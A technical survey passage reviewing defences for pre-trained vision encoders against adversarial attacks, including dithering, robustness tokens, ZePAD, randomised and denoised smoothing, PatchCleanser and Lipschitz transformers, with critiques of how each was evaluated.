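Dithering is an old technique for reproducing a picture with only a few colours. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) uses it to protect frozen encoders without training. The method uses Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which goes through the pixels row by row, rounds each colour value to the nearest of $K$ levels, and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels it hasn't reached yet.

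With three levels (0, 127.5 and 255), a red value of 120 becomes 127.5. That is 7.5 too high, so the algorithm subtracts that amount in total from the neighbouring pixels. If an attacker has raised the value to 123, the pixel still becomes 127.5, but the neighbours lose only 4.5. The attacker's change has moved to the neighbours, where it may push another pixel to a different level. This scrambles fine patterns but roughly preserves local average brightness, so a broad, smooth perturbation should have a better chance of surviving.

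An optional Gaussian blur then smooths the dots. Belousov and colleagues tested the defence on a DINOv2 ViT-Small for classification, segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval. They also tested it on captioning and question answering with PaliGemma, a vision-language model with a frozen image encoder. The attacks used a perturbation budget of 3/255 and 50 steps.

The strongest attack, the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), randomly resizes, flips or rotates individual blocks in copies of the image, then averages gradients over those copies. This makes the perturbation more likely to survive processing. The table gives classification accuracy on Pascal VOC, a standard photograph collection. The "informed" attacker knows that the defence uses dithering.

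| Processing | Clean | PGD | SIA | Informed SIA, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | – |
| JPEG | 94.6% | 52.7% | 2.8% | – |
| Blur alone | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Three-level dithering | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Three-level dithering and blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% | 77.3% |
| Strong diffusion denoising | 80.6% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 78.0% |

Blur alone raises accuracy under PGD from zero to 88.6%, so simple processing can defeat an attacker who doesn't expect any. Adding dithering to blur makes almost no difference under PGD but raises accuracy by 10 points under SIA. Diffusion denoising gives about the same protection but lowers clean accuracy by 14 points instead of 4.

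On clean images, the defence lowers scores more for tasks that need detail. With three levels and blur, the segmentation score fell from 79.3 to 72.1 and the retrieval score from 84.5 to 77.1. PaliGemma's caption score fell by a quarter, from 24.9 to 18.7, but on images attacked with SIA the defence raised it from 5.8 to 16.6.

The informed attacker simulates only part of the defence. At some or all steps, the attack reduces the image to a chosen number of levels, using BPDA for the gradient. As described, it leaves out the blur, even though blur is differentiable. A fixed blur followed by an undefended network is still an undefended network, so PGD through both should break it. Blur alone still scores 67.4% in the last column, which strongly suggests that the attack is too weak.

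Another reason for doubt is that the attack did worse when it took the defence into account, and knowing more about a defence shouldn't make an attacker less successful. Against three levels with blur, the model kept 89.9% accuracy when the attacker simulated three levels at every step, and 79.6% when the attacker ignored the defence. The simulation weakened the attack so much that even the undefended model kept 91.6%. Belousov and colleagues attribute this to over-constrained gradients, and they report the worst case over ten settings. But since Athalye and colleagues broke plain rounding of colour values with BPDA, a full attack on dithering and blur would probably lower the 77.3% considerably.

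Dithering appears to work better with larger encoders. On retrieval, a DINOv2 ViT-Large with three-level dithering and no blur scored 88.6 on clean images and 88.9 under ordinary SIA, compared with 77.1 and 72.0 for ViT-Small. The ViT-Large score didn't fall, so the attack had no effect after dithering, but this is weak evidence of how well the combination would resist an attack built for it.

### Robustness tokens

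A vision transformer accepts a sequence of any length, so a defender can add tokens to it. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, train ten extra vectors $r$ and keep them secret. With $f$ for the frozen encoder and $[r, x]$ for the image tokens with the extra ones attached, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\cos\big(f([r, x]),\, f(x)\big) + \cos\big(f([r, x_{\text{adv}}]),\, f(x)\big)\Big] .$$

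The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were. The second pulls the features of attacked images back to those of the clean originals. FARE has the same aim, but here training changes only $r$. Training takes about 200 steps with eight ImageNet pictures each, or about 1,600 in total. A single extra token helped a great deal, and using more than ten brought little or no further gain.

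The table shows ImageNet accuracy for DINOv2 encoders, without and then with the tokens.

| Encoder | Clean | PGD, 30 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 80.0% → 78.5% | 0.0% → 31.9% | 0.5% → 29.5% |
| ViT-Base | 83.4% → 83.1% | 0.0% → 50.0% | 0.9% → 46.4% |
| ViT-Large | 85.5% → 84.2% | 0.3% → 62.9% | 1.8% → 60.1% |

On segmentation, adding the tokens raised ViT-Base's score under attack from 3.1 to 23.4 and barely changed its clean score (45.1 without tokens, 45.0 with them). For these clean results, Pulfer and colleagues trained new linear heads separately for each version of the encoder. An operator who has to keep an existing head would need to measure the drop in clean score again.

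The attacks were weaker than their stated budget of 8/255 suggests. Pulfer and colleagues also required a PSNR of at least 40 dB between the clean and the attacked image, which limits the typical change to 2.55 brightness levels. Changing every value by the full 8 levels would give only 30 dB.

A bigger problem is that every attack targeted the original encoder without the tokens. The paper calls these attacks white-box because the attacker knows the published weights, but they are transfer attacks from a surrogate that differs from the target by ten tokens. The AutoAttack results have the same limitation, since Square Attack, for instance, never queried the defended model.

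Keeping the tokens secret is reasonable in itself, because the defender can replace them in 200 steps. However, an attacker can train tokens just as quickly. If separately trained sets affect the encoder in similar ways, a perturbation made against several of them may also work against the secret set. Pulfer and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it to future research. Testing it would take little compute and could be done by training ten sets, running PGD on the average over nine, and trying the result on the tenth.

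The tokens may work by restoring a few extreme values inside the network. Large transformers produce some activations far bigger than the rest, and attacks on a DINOv2 and an OpenCLIP ViT-Large made these much smaller. The tokens restored these activations in DINOv2 but seemed to push them even higher in OpenCLIP. The evidence comes from one image per model, so this explanation is tentative.

### Correcting features in anomaly detection

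The defect detector that Khan and Krawczyk attacked compares DINOv2 patch features with those from reference pictures of a few faultless items. Their defence also leaves the encoder frozen and uses only those reference pictures. It has one part before the encoder and one after it.

PatchShift shifts the image several times by a small random number of pixels, runs each version through the encoder, and takes the median distance for each patch. An attacker optimises a perturbation for one division into patches. DINOv2 uses patches 14 pixels wide, so a shift of 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically moves about half of the pixels into a different patch. The median filters out the perturbation as long as it works on fewer than half of the versions.

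FeaturePurifier is a small network that resembles CeTaD but corrects features instead of pixels. It learns to move disturbed patch features back towards clean ones. Khan and Krawczyk train it on noisy and attacked copies of the reference pictures. None of these pictures contains a defect, so the purifier never trains on the most worrying attack, which makes a defective item look normal.

Khan and Krawczyk report that, across three benchmarks with four reference images each, the defense raises AUROC under attack by about 27% and per-region overlap by about 51%, while lowering scores on clean images by at most about 3 points. But the defended detector's AUROC on MVTec-AD is still only 76.2%, so it ranks a faultless item as more anomalous than a defective one about a quarter of the time, which is poor for quality control.

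The defence also reportedly holds under adaptive attack. An adaptive attacker has to average gradients over the random shifts and differentiate through the purifier. The attacker should also retrain the attack's distance-predicting network on purified features, because otherwise the gradient reflects the undefended detector.

### ZePAD

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* describes ZePAD, which surrounds a public encoder with others. It doesn't keep the encoder frozen, so it suits an operator who can modify a local copy. ZePAD adversarially fine-tunes two public encoders that come from different pre-training methods, and trains a third on the operator's own clean images. Each has its own classification head. If $m_i$ is the highest class probability from branch $i$, its vote has the weight

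$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k}, \qquad c_i = m_i\, e^{3(m_i - 0.5)} .$$

The idea is that a network is more confident on images like those it trained on, so the clean branch should dominate on ordinary images and the other two branches on attacked ones.

Most tests use the small ResNet-18, with 11 pre-training methods and six classification datasets. The main attack is AdvEncoder, which computes a universal perturbation from the public encoder. The table gives averages over the 11 methods, without and then with ZePAD, for encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with a perturbation budget of 10/255.

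| Task | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% → 93.6% | 22.4% → 78.3% |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 82.6% → 82.5% | 52.0% → 73.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.4% → 94.6% | 13.1% → 87.0% |

The 28-point gain on clean SVHN images is not really a benefit of the defence, because ZePAD includes an encoder trained on SVHN, while the baseline uses one pre-trained on CIFAR-10, which contains no digits. A fairer baseline would be the SVHN encoder on its own. The claim of "zero sacrifice" also does not hold in every test. In a separate comparison with a pair of public encoders, ZePAD's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.9 points lower.

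ZePAD also lets one round of adversarial fine-tuning serve many tasks, though accuracy under attack is lower than when the fine-tuning uses the task's own dataset. On SVHN, it was 59.5% after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.0% after fine-tuning on SVHN itself.

The voting formula contributes little. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 75.8% with plain averaging of the three branches and 77.7% with the formula. An informed attacker could also exploit the formula. Suppose the attacker makes the clean branch 99% sure of a wrong class while the two robust branches each give the right class 60%. The clean branch then gets 73% of the weight, and the system answers wrongly. An attacker who can compute the clean branch's gradients should easily make it confidently wrong, because it has had no adversarial training.

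No published test gives the attacker that ability. In the paper's "white-box" setting, the attacker has both public encoders, but not their fine-tuned versions, the local encoder or the heads. Accuracy averaged 80.1% on CIFAR-10 and 52.4% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. The paper also tests adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders, including a ViT-B/32, and reports 80% to 97% accuracy under attack on three datasets. The attacks in that experiment appear to come from the small encoders, so CLIP was probably never the target.

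### What each defence needs

| Defence | Access to the deployed model | Attacked examples | Training | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CeTaD | Gradients, but no changes to weights | One per class | Layer-norm weights of the defender | One pass through a second transformer |
| Dithering and blur | None | None, except to choose the number of levels | None | One scan of the pixels and a blur |
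| Robustness tokens | Gradients, and a way to insert tokens | 1,600 images | About 200 steps | About 4% more tokens for a 224×224 image |
| PatchShift and FeaturePurifier | Patch features, and gradients for training | Copies of the few reference pictures | One small network | One encoder pass per shift, plus a small network |
| ZePAD | Weights, which it changes | A copy of the training set | 20 epochs for each of two encoders, plus a third encoder | Two more encoders |

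ZePAD's measured slowdown was only about 30%, but the test used ResNet-18, which is probably too small to fully use the fast graphics processor it ran on. Running three large transformers could take close to three times as long as running one.

Dithering and blur are the only options in the table for a model behind a closed interface, and they are easy enough to try. They should stop attackers who ran PGD on a public encoder without expecting any processing. Robustness tokens offer similar protection on DINOv2 with a much smaller loss of clean performance, provided the operator can access the token sequence.

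The evidence that FARE resists an attacker who knows the defence is better than the evidence for any of these methods. It comes from attacks on LLaVA with FARE's robust encoder in place. An operator who can't retrain a vision-language model may still be able to swap its image encoder, which is worth checking before adding defences around the old one.

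## Certified guarantees built on pre-trained models

A better attack can always lower a measured robust accuracy, as happened with many purifiers. A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given budget can change the model's prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with such a proof. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that budget, and masked gradients can't inflate it. On ImageNet, certified classifiers lost much of their clean accuracy until researchers began building them from large pre-trained models.

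### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a steadier one, $g$, by holding a vote over noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\delta) = c\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I) .$$

Moving the image a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can only change gradually. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how gradually. If a class wins a share $p$ of the copies, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $r$ leaves it with at least

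$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big) ,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The class keeps its majority while this share is above one half, which gives a certified radius of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) .$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.84$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 0.99 and the radius is about 0.50. A perturbation of length 0.25 could lower the winning class's share to 69% at worst, so the prediction would not change.

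Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a small first sample picks the likely winning label and a much larger one gives a lower bound on $p$. If 8,400 of 10,000 copies get the winning label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.83, and the radius shrinks from 0.50 to 0.47. At that confidence level, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

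The sample size also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the bound is only 0.9993 and the radius is $3.2\sigma$. More noise raises this cap and lowers the agreement needed for a given radius. A radius of 0.5 requires 97.7% agreement at $\sigma = 0.25$, but only 69% at $\sigma = 1$. However, more noise also makes the object harder for the classifier to recognise.

### Denoised smoothing

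Ordinary classifiers recognise little under noise this strong, so early certified models trained on noisy images and lost clean accuracy. Salman and colleagues found a way to keep the classifier unchanged in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020). They put a trained denoiser in front of it and smoothed the pair:

$$f(x+\delta) = f_{\text{clf}}\big(\mathrm{denoise}(x+\delta)\big) .$$

The proof still holds because it assumes nothing about $f$. De³ has the same structure, with noise of $\sigma = 70/255 \approx 0.27$. However, it gives no certificate because it makes a single prediction instead of counting votes.

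Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used two published models without training either. The denoiser was a diffusion model with 552 million parameters, and the classifier was BEiT-Large, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters pre-trained, like MAE, by filling in masked patches. The noise level that a diffusion model is trained to handle at step $t$ depends on a factor $\alpha_t$, so they chose the step at which $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$.

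The method runs the denoiser once on each noisy copy of the image, whereas most diffusion purifiers run theirs many times. A single pass produces a blurry but mostly faithful image. The standard multi-step process adds fresh noise at each step and can introduce details that belong to another class.

Pre-training the diffusion model on the full range of noise levels also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, a classifier was 72.3% accurate on images cleaned by a denoiser trained this way, and 60.1% accurate on images cleaned by one trained only for that noise level.

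The table gives the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet images that they classified correctly with a certificate of at least the stated $\ell_2$ radius.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The best earlier result at radius 0.5 was 57%, and Salman and colleagues' own denoisers reached 33%. The zeros appear where the radius exceeds the cap of $3.2\sigma$. Papers usually quote the best figure in each column, but an operator has to choose one row.

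### Results since 2022

Later work fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images. Heavy noise sometimes erases the object, and training on such an image with its original label teaches the classifier a false association. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, therefore keep only the denoised copies that the classifier still labels correctly. They add adversarial training only for images whose copies are all labelled correctly. When they dropped that condition on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell to 11%. On ImageNet, they updated only 0.9 million weights of a ViT-B/16.

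In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) instead search for the noise that makes the denoised image most misleading, then train on the result. The table uses the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, no training | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
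| Jang and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% |
| Fine-tuning on random noise, tested by Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

The highest figure here at radius 0.5 is 74%, but it was measured on 100 images, so its 95% interval runs from about 65% to 82%. The 71.9% figure is better supported, though it is almost the same as the 2022 result. Fine-tuning has clearly helped at larger radii. The record may be higher, because neither paper's ImageNet comparison includes two diffusion-based methods from 2023, one by Xiao and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lists both among the best at small radii.

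Sun and colleagues choose the noise level $\sigma$ separately for each image. A second smoothed model makes that choice, and the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. On ImageNet, this method certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. A fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 did better up to radius 1.5, with 64.4% at radius 0.5, but certified nothing at radius 2, where a fixed $\sigma$ of 1 certified 24.0%. The method is therefore a compromise for someone who needs one system to certify images at both small and large radii.

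### How little a radius of 0.5 covers

Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, an $\ell_2$ length of 0.5 allows a change of

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0013 \approx \frac{0.33}{255}$$

per value, a third of one brightness level and too little for an image file to store. The same budget would let the attacker change about 16,000 values, or 11% of them, by one full level. The newsletter author dblalock (2022) makes the same point by noting that an image of this size can have a length of up to 388.

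The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to about 6.1, twelve times the certified radius. With 10,000 copies, even $\sigma = 1$ can't certify a radius beyond 3.2. Certified accuracy is also far below what seems achievable, judging by results under attack. AdvXL's largest model kept 70.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, while the best certified accuracy above is 40% at that radius. AdvXL's larger images may explain part of the gap.

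The guarantee covers some threats that attack-based tests miss. Because the proof makes no assumptions about $f$, it holds even if the classifier contains a backdoor, provided the trigger's $\ell_2$ norm is smaller than the certified radius. BadVision's faint trigger, with a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel value, can have an $\ell_2$ norm of about 12 at this image size, so the guarantee would not cover it.

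### Patches as a threat model

A patch attacker, such as the one in AdvCLIP, controls every pixel in a small region anywhere in the image and none outside it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of physical attacks, many of them patch attacks, including stickers on traffic signs and printed clothing that hides people from detectors.

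Certificates for small perturbations do not help against patch attacks. Turning a 32×32 square from black to white alters only about 2% of a 224×224 image, but it changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 55, far more than these certificates cover. Because the patch covers a limited area, the defender can instead check whether the prediction stays the same when part of the image is missing.

Vision transformers have two likely advantages in handling partly masked images. A masked region mostly covers whole tokens, and attention can give these little weight. The transformer can also drop them entirely, as MAE's encoder does. A convolutional network has to process the masked region, and its filters mix the region's edges into the surrounding features.

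### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a defence that works with any classifier. For patches of up to 32×32 pixels, it uses a 64×64 mask at 36 positions, spaced at most 33 pixels apart. Neighbouring positions overlap enough that the mask covers the whole patch in at least one of them, wherever the patch is.

Suppose a photograph shows a bus, and a patch makes the classifier answer "toaster":

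1. PatchCleanser classifies 36 copies with one mask each. The mask that hides the patch gives "bus". Another hides half of it and happens to give "tram". The other 34 give "toaster".
2. It tests the minority answer "tram" by keeping that mask in place and adding each of the 36 masks in turn. One of these hides the patch and gives "bus", so the answers disagree and PatchCleanser rejects "tram".
3. It tests "bus" in the same way. The first mask already hides the patch, so all 36 answers are "bus". PatchCleanser returns "bus", although 34 of the first 36 copies had voted for "toaster".

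If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, PatchCleanser can't return a wrong label when a patch is added. If the first-round predictions all agree, they must be correct, because one of the masks hides the patch. If they disagree, any wrong minority prediction is rejected, because adding a second mask that hides the patch changes the prediction to the correct label. If every minority prediction is rejected, PatchCleanser returns the majority prediction, which must be correct because a correct minority prediction would have been accepted.

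The proof uses no random sampling and covers attackers who know the whole defence. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent for three classifiers.

| Classifier | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended (2% patch) | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 84.8 | 83.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
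| ResMLP | 80.2 | 79.4 | 58.4 | 53.8 | 50.7 |

The best earlier defence in the comparison had 26.0% certified accuracy against a 2% patch and 54.6% clean accuracy. The transformer leads ResNet-50 by 9 points in certified accuracy but by only about 2 on clean images, which is consistent with it tolerating missing regions better. ResMLP also splits the image into blocks but has no attention, and its certified accuracy against 2% patches is slightly higher than ResNet-50's despite lower clean accuracy. Splitting the image into blocks may therefore help as well as attention, although differences in training could also explain such small gaps.

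The guarantee depends on the size, shape and number of patches the defender assumes. With the same number of masks, certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a 64×64 patch and 20.5% for one covering a quarter of the image. On 500 test images, certified accuracy was 68.2% against a 1% square, 49.8% against any rectangle of that area and 45.8% against two such squares. The guarantee no longer holds if the patch is larger than the defender assumed or if there is a faint perturbation elsewhere in the image.

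An operator also can't certify an incoming photograph this way, because the check needs the clean image and its correct label. The 62.1% is an estimate of how often the guarantee will hold. Randomised smoothing does give a radius for each incoming image, and if an attack changed the image by less than that radius, the clean original would have received the same label.

### Smoothed ViT

Smoothed ViT, which Salman, Jain and colleagues proposed in 2021, classifies an image from one narrow vertical strip at a time and takes a vote over all strip positions. A patch $m$ pixels wide can touch at most $m + b - 1$ strips of width $b$. With $m = 32$ and $b = 19$, that is 50 of 224 strips. The patch could move each of those votes from the winning class to the runner-up, which would cut the lead by two, so a lead of more than 100 votes guarantees that the patch cannot change the prediction.

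The transformer reduces the computation this requires because it can drop the blank tokens. A 19-pixel strip touches at most 42 of the 196 tokens. But PatchCleanser has an advantage in accuracy because a strip shows much less of an object than a picture with one or two holes. Smoothed ViT's forerunner, which applied the same vote to a convolutional network, had 44.4% clean and 14.0% certified accuracy in Xiang and colleagues' comparison for a patch covering 2% of the image. Both Smoothed ViT and PatchCleanser date from 2021, and newer defences may have overtaken them.

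### Transformers with built-in bounds

A network can also carry its own certificate if its design limits how fast the output can change. It has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2$$

for all pairs of inputs. The gap between two logits then changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$ under a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$, so a larger lead guarantees the prediction. With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 36/255$, the winning logit needs a lead of 0.20. Checking this takes one forward pass.

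Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. In *LIPSHIFT* (2025), Menon, Franco and Günnemann therefore start from a transformer variant that shifts some channels to neighbouring positions instead of using attention. They also replace the normalisation and activation layers with ones that have tight Lipschitz bounds. The table gives certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). CertViT keeps a modified form of attention and starts from pre-trained weights, while CHORD LiResNet is convolutional.

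| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | 33.1% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | 65.2% | 35.8% | 28.1% |
| CHORD LiResNet | 78.1% | 50.1% | 37.0% |

LipShiFT trails a convolutional network of the same size by 9 to 14 points and has no result on full ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 79.3% at the larger radius of 0.25 with a fine-tuned ViT-B/16, though they needed 100,000 noisy copies per image. Menon and colleagues also multiply LipShiFT's bound by a factor below 1 to compensate for dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, and they describe this adjustment as empirical. Unless the reduced bound is provably still an upper bound, LipShiFT's figures are not strictly certificates.

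### Forward passes per image

| Method | To certify an image | To classify an image |
|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing on ImageNet | About 10,000, each through denoiser and classifier | Fewer, if the vote is clear |
| PatchCleanser with 36 masks | Up to 666 different masked copies | 36 if all agree, plus 36 for each minority answer tested |
| Smoothed ViT, one strip per pixel column | 224 short passes | 224 short passes |
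| LipShiFT | 1 | 1 |

Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100 graphics processor, with batches of 32. One certificate takes about 8 minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or about 4 hours if it is the time for each noisy copy. PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds to classify an image with 36 masks. With fewer masks, it took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

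Lin and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 494 times for smoothing on small devices. Their method treats the network's feature extractor as linear around the image, derives an approximate distribution of class probabilities and samples from it instead of running the network on noisy copies of the image. The confidence interval covers the sampling error but not the error of the linear approximation, so the radius is an estimate, not a proven guarantee for the network.
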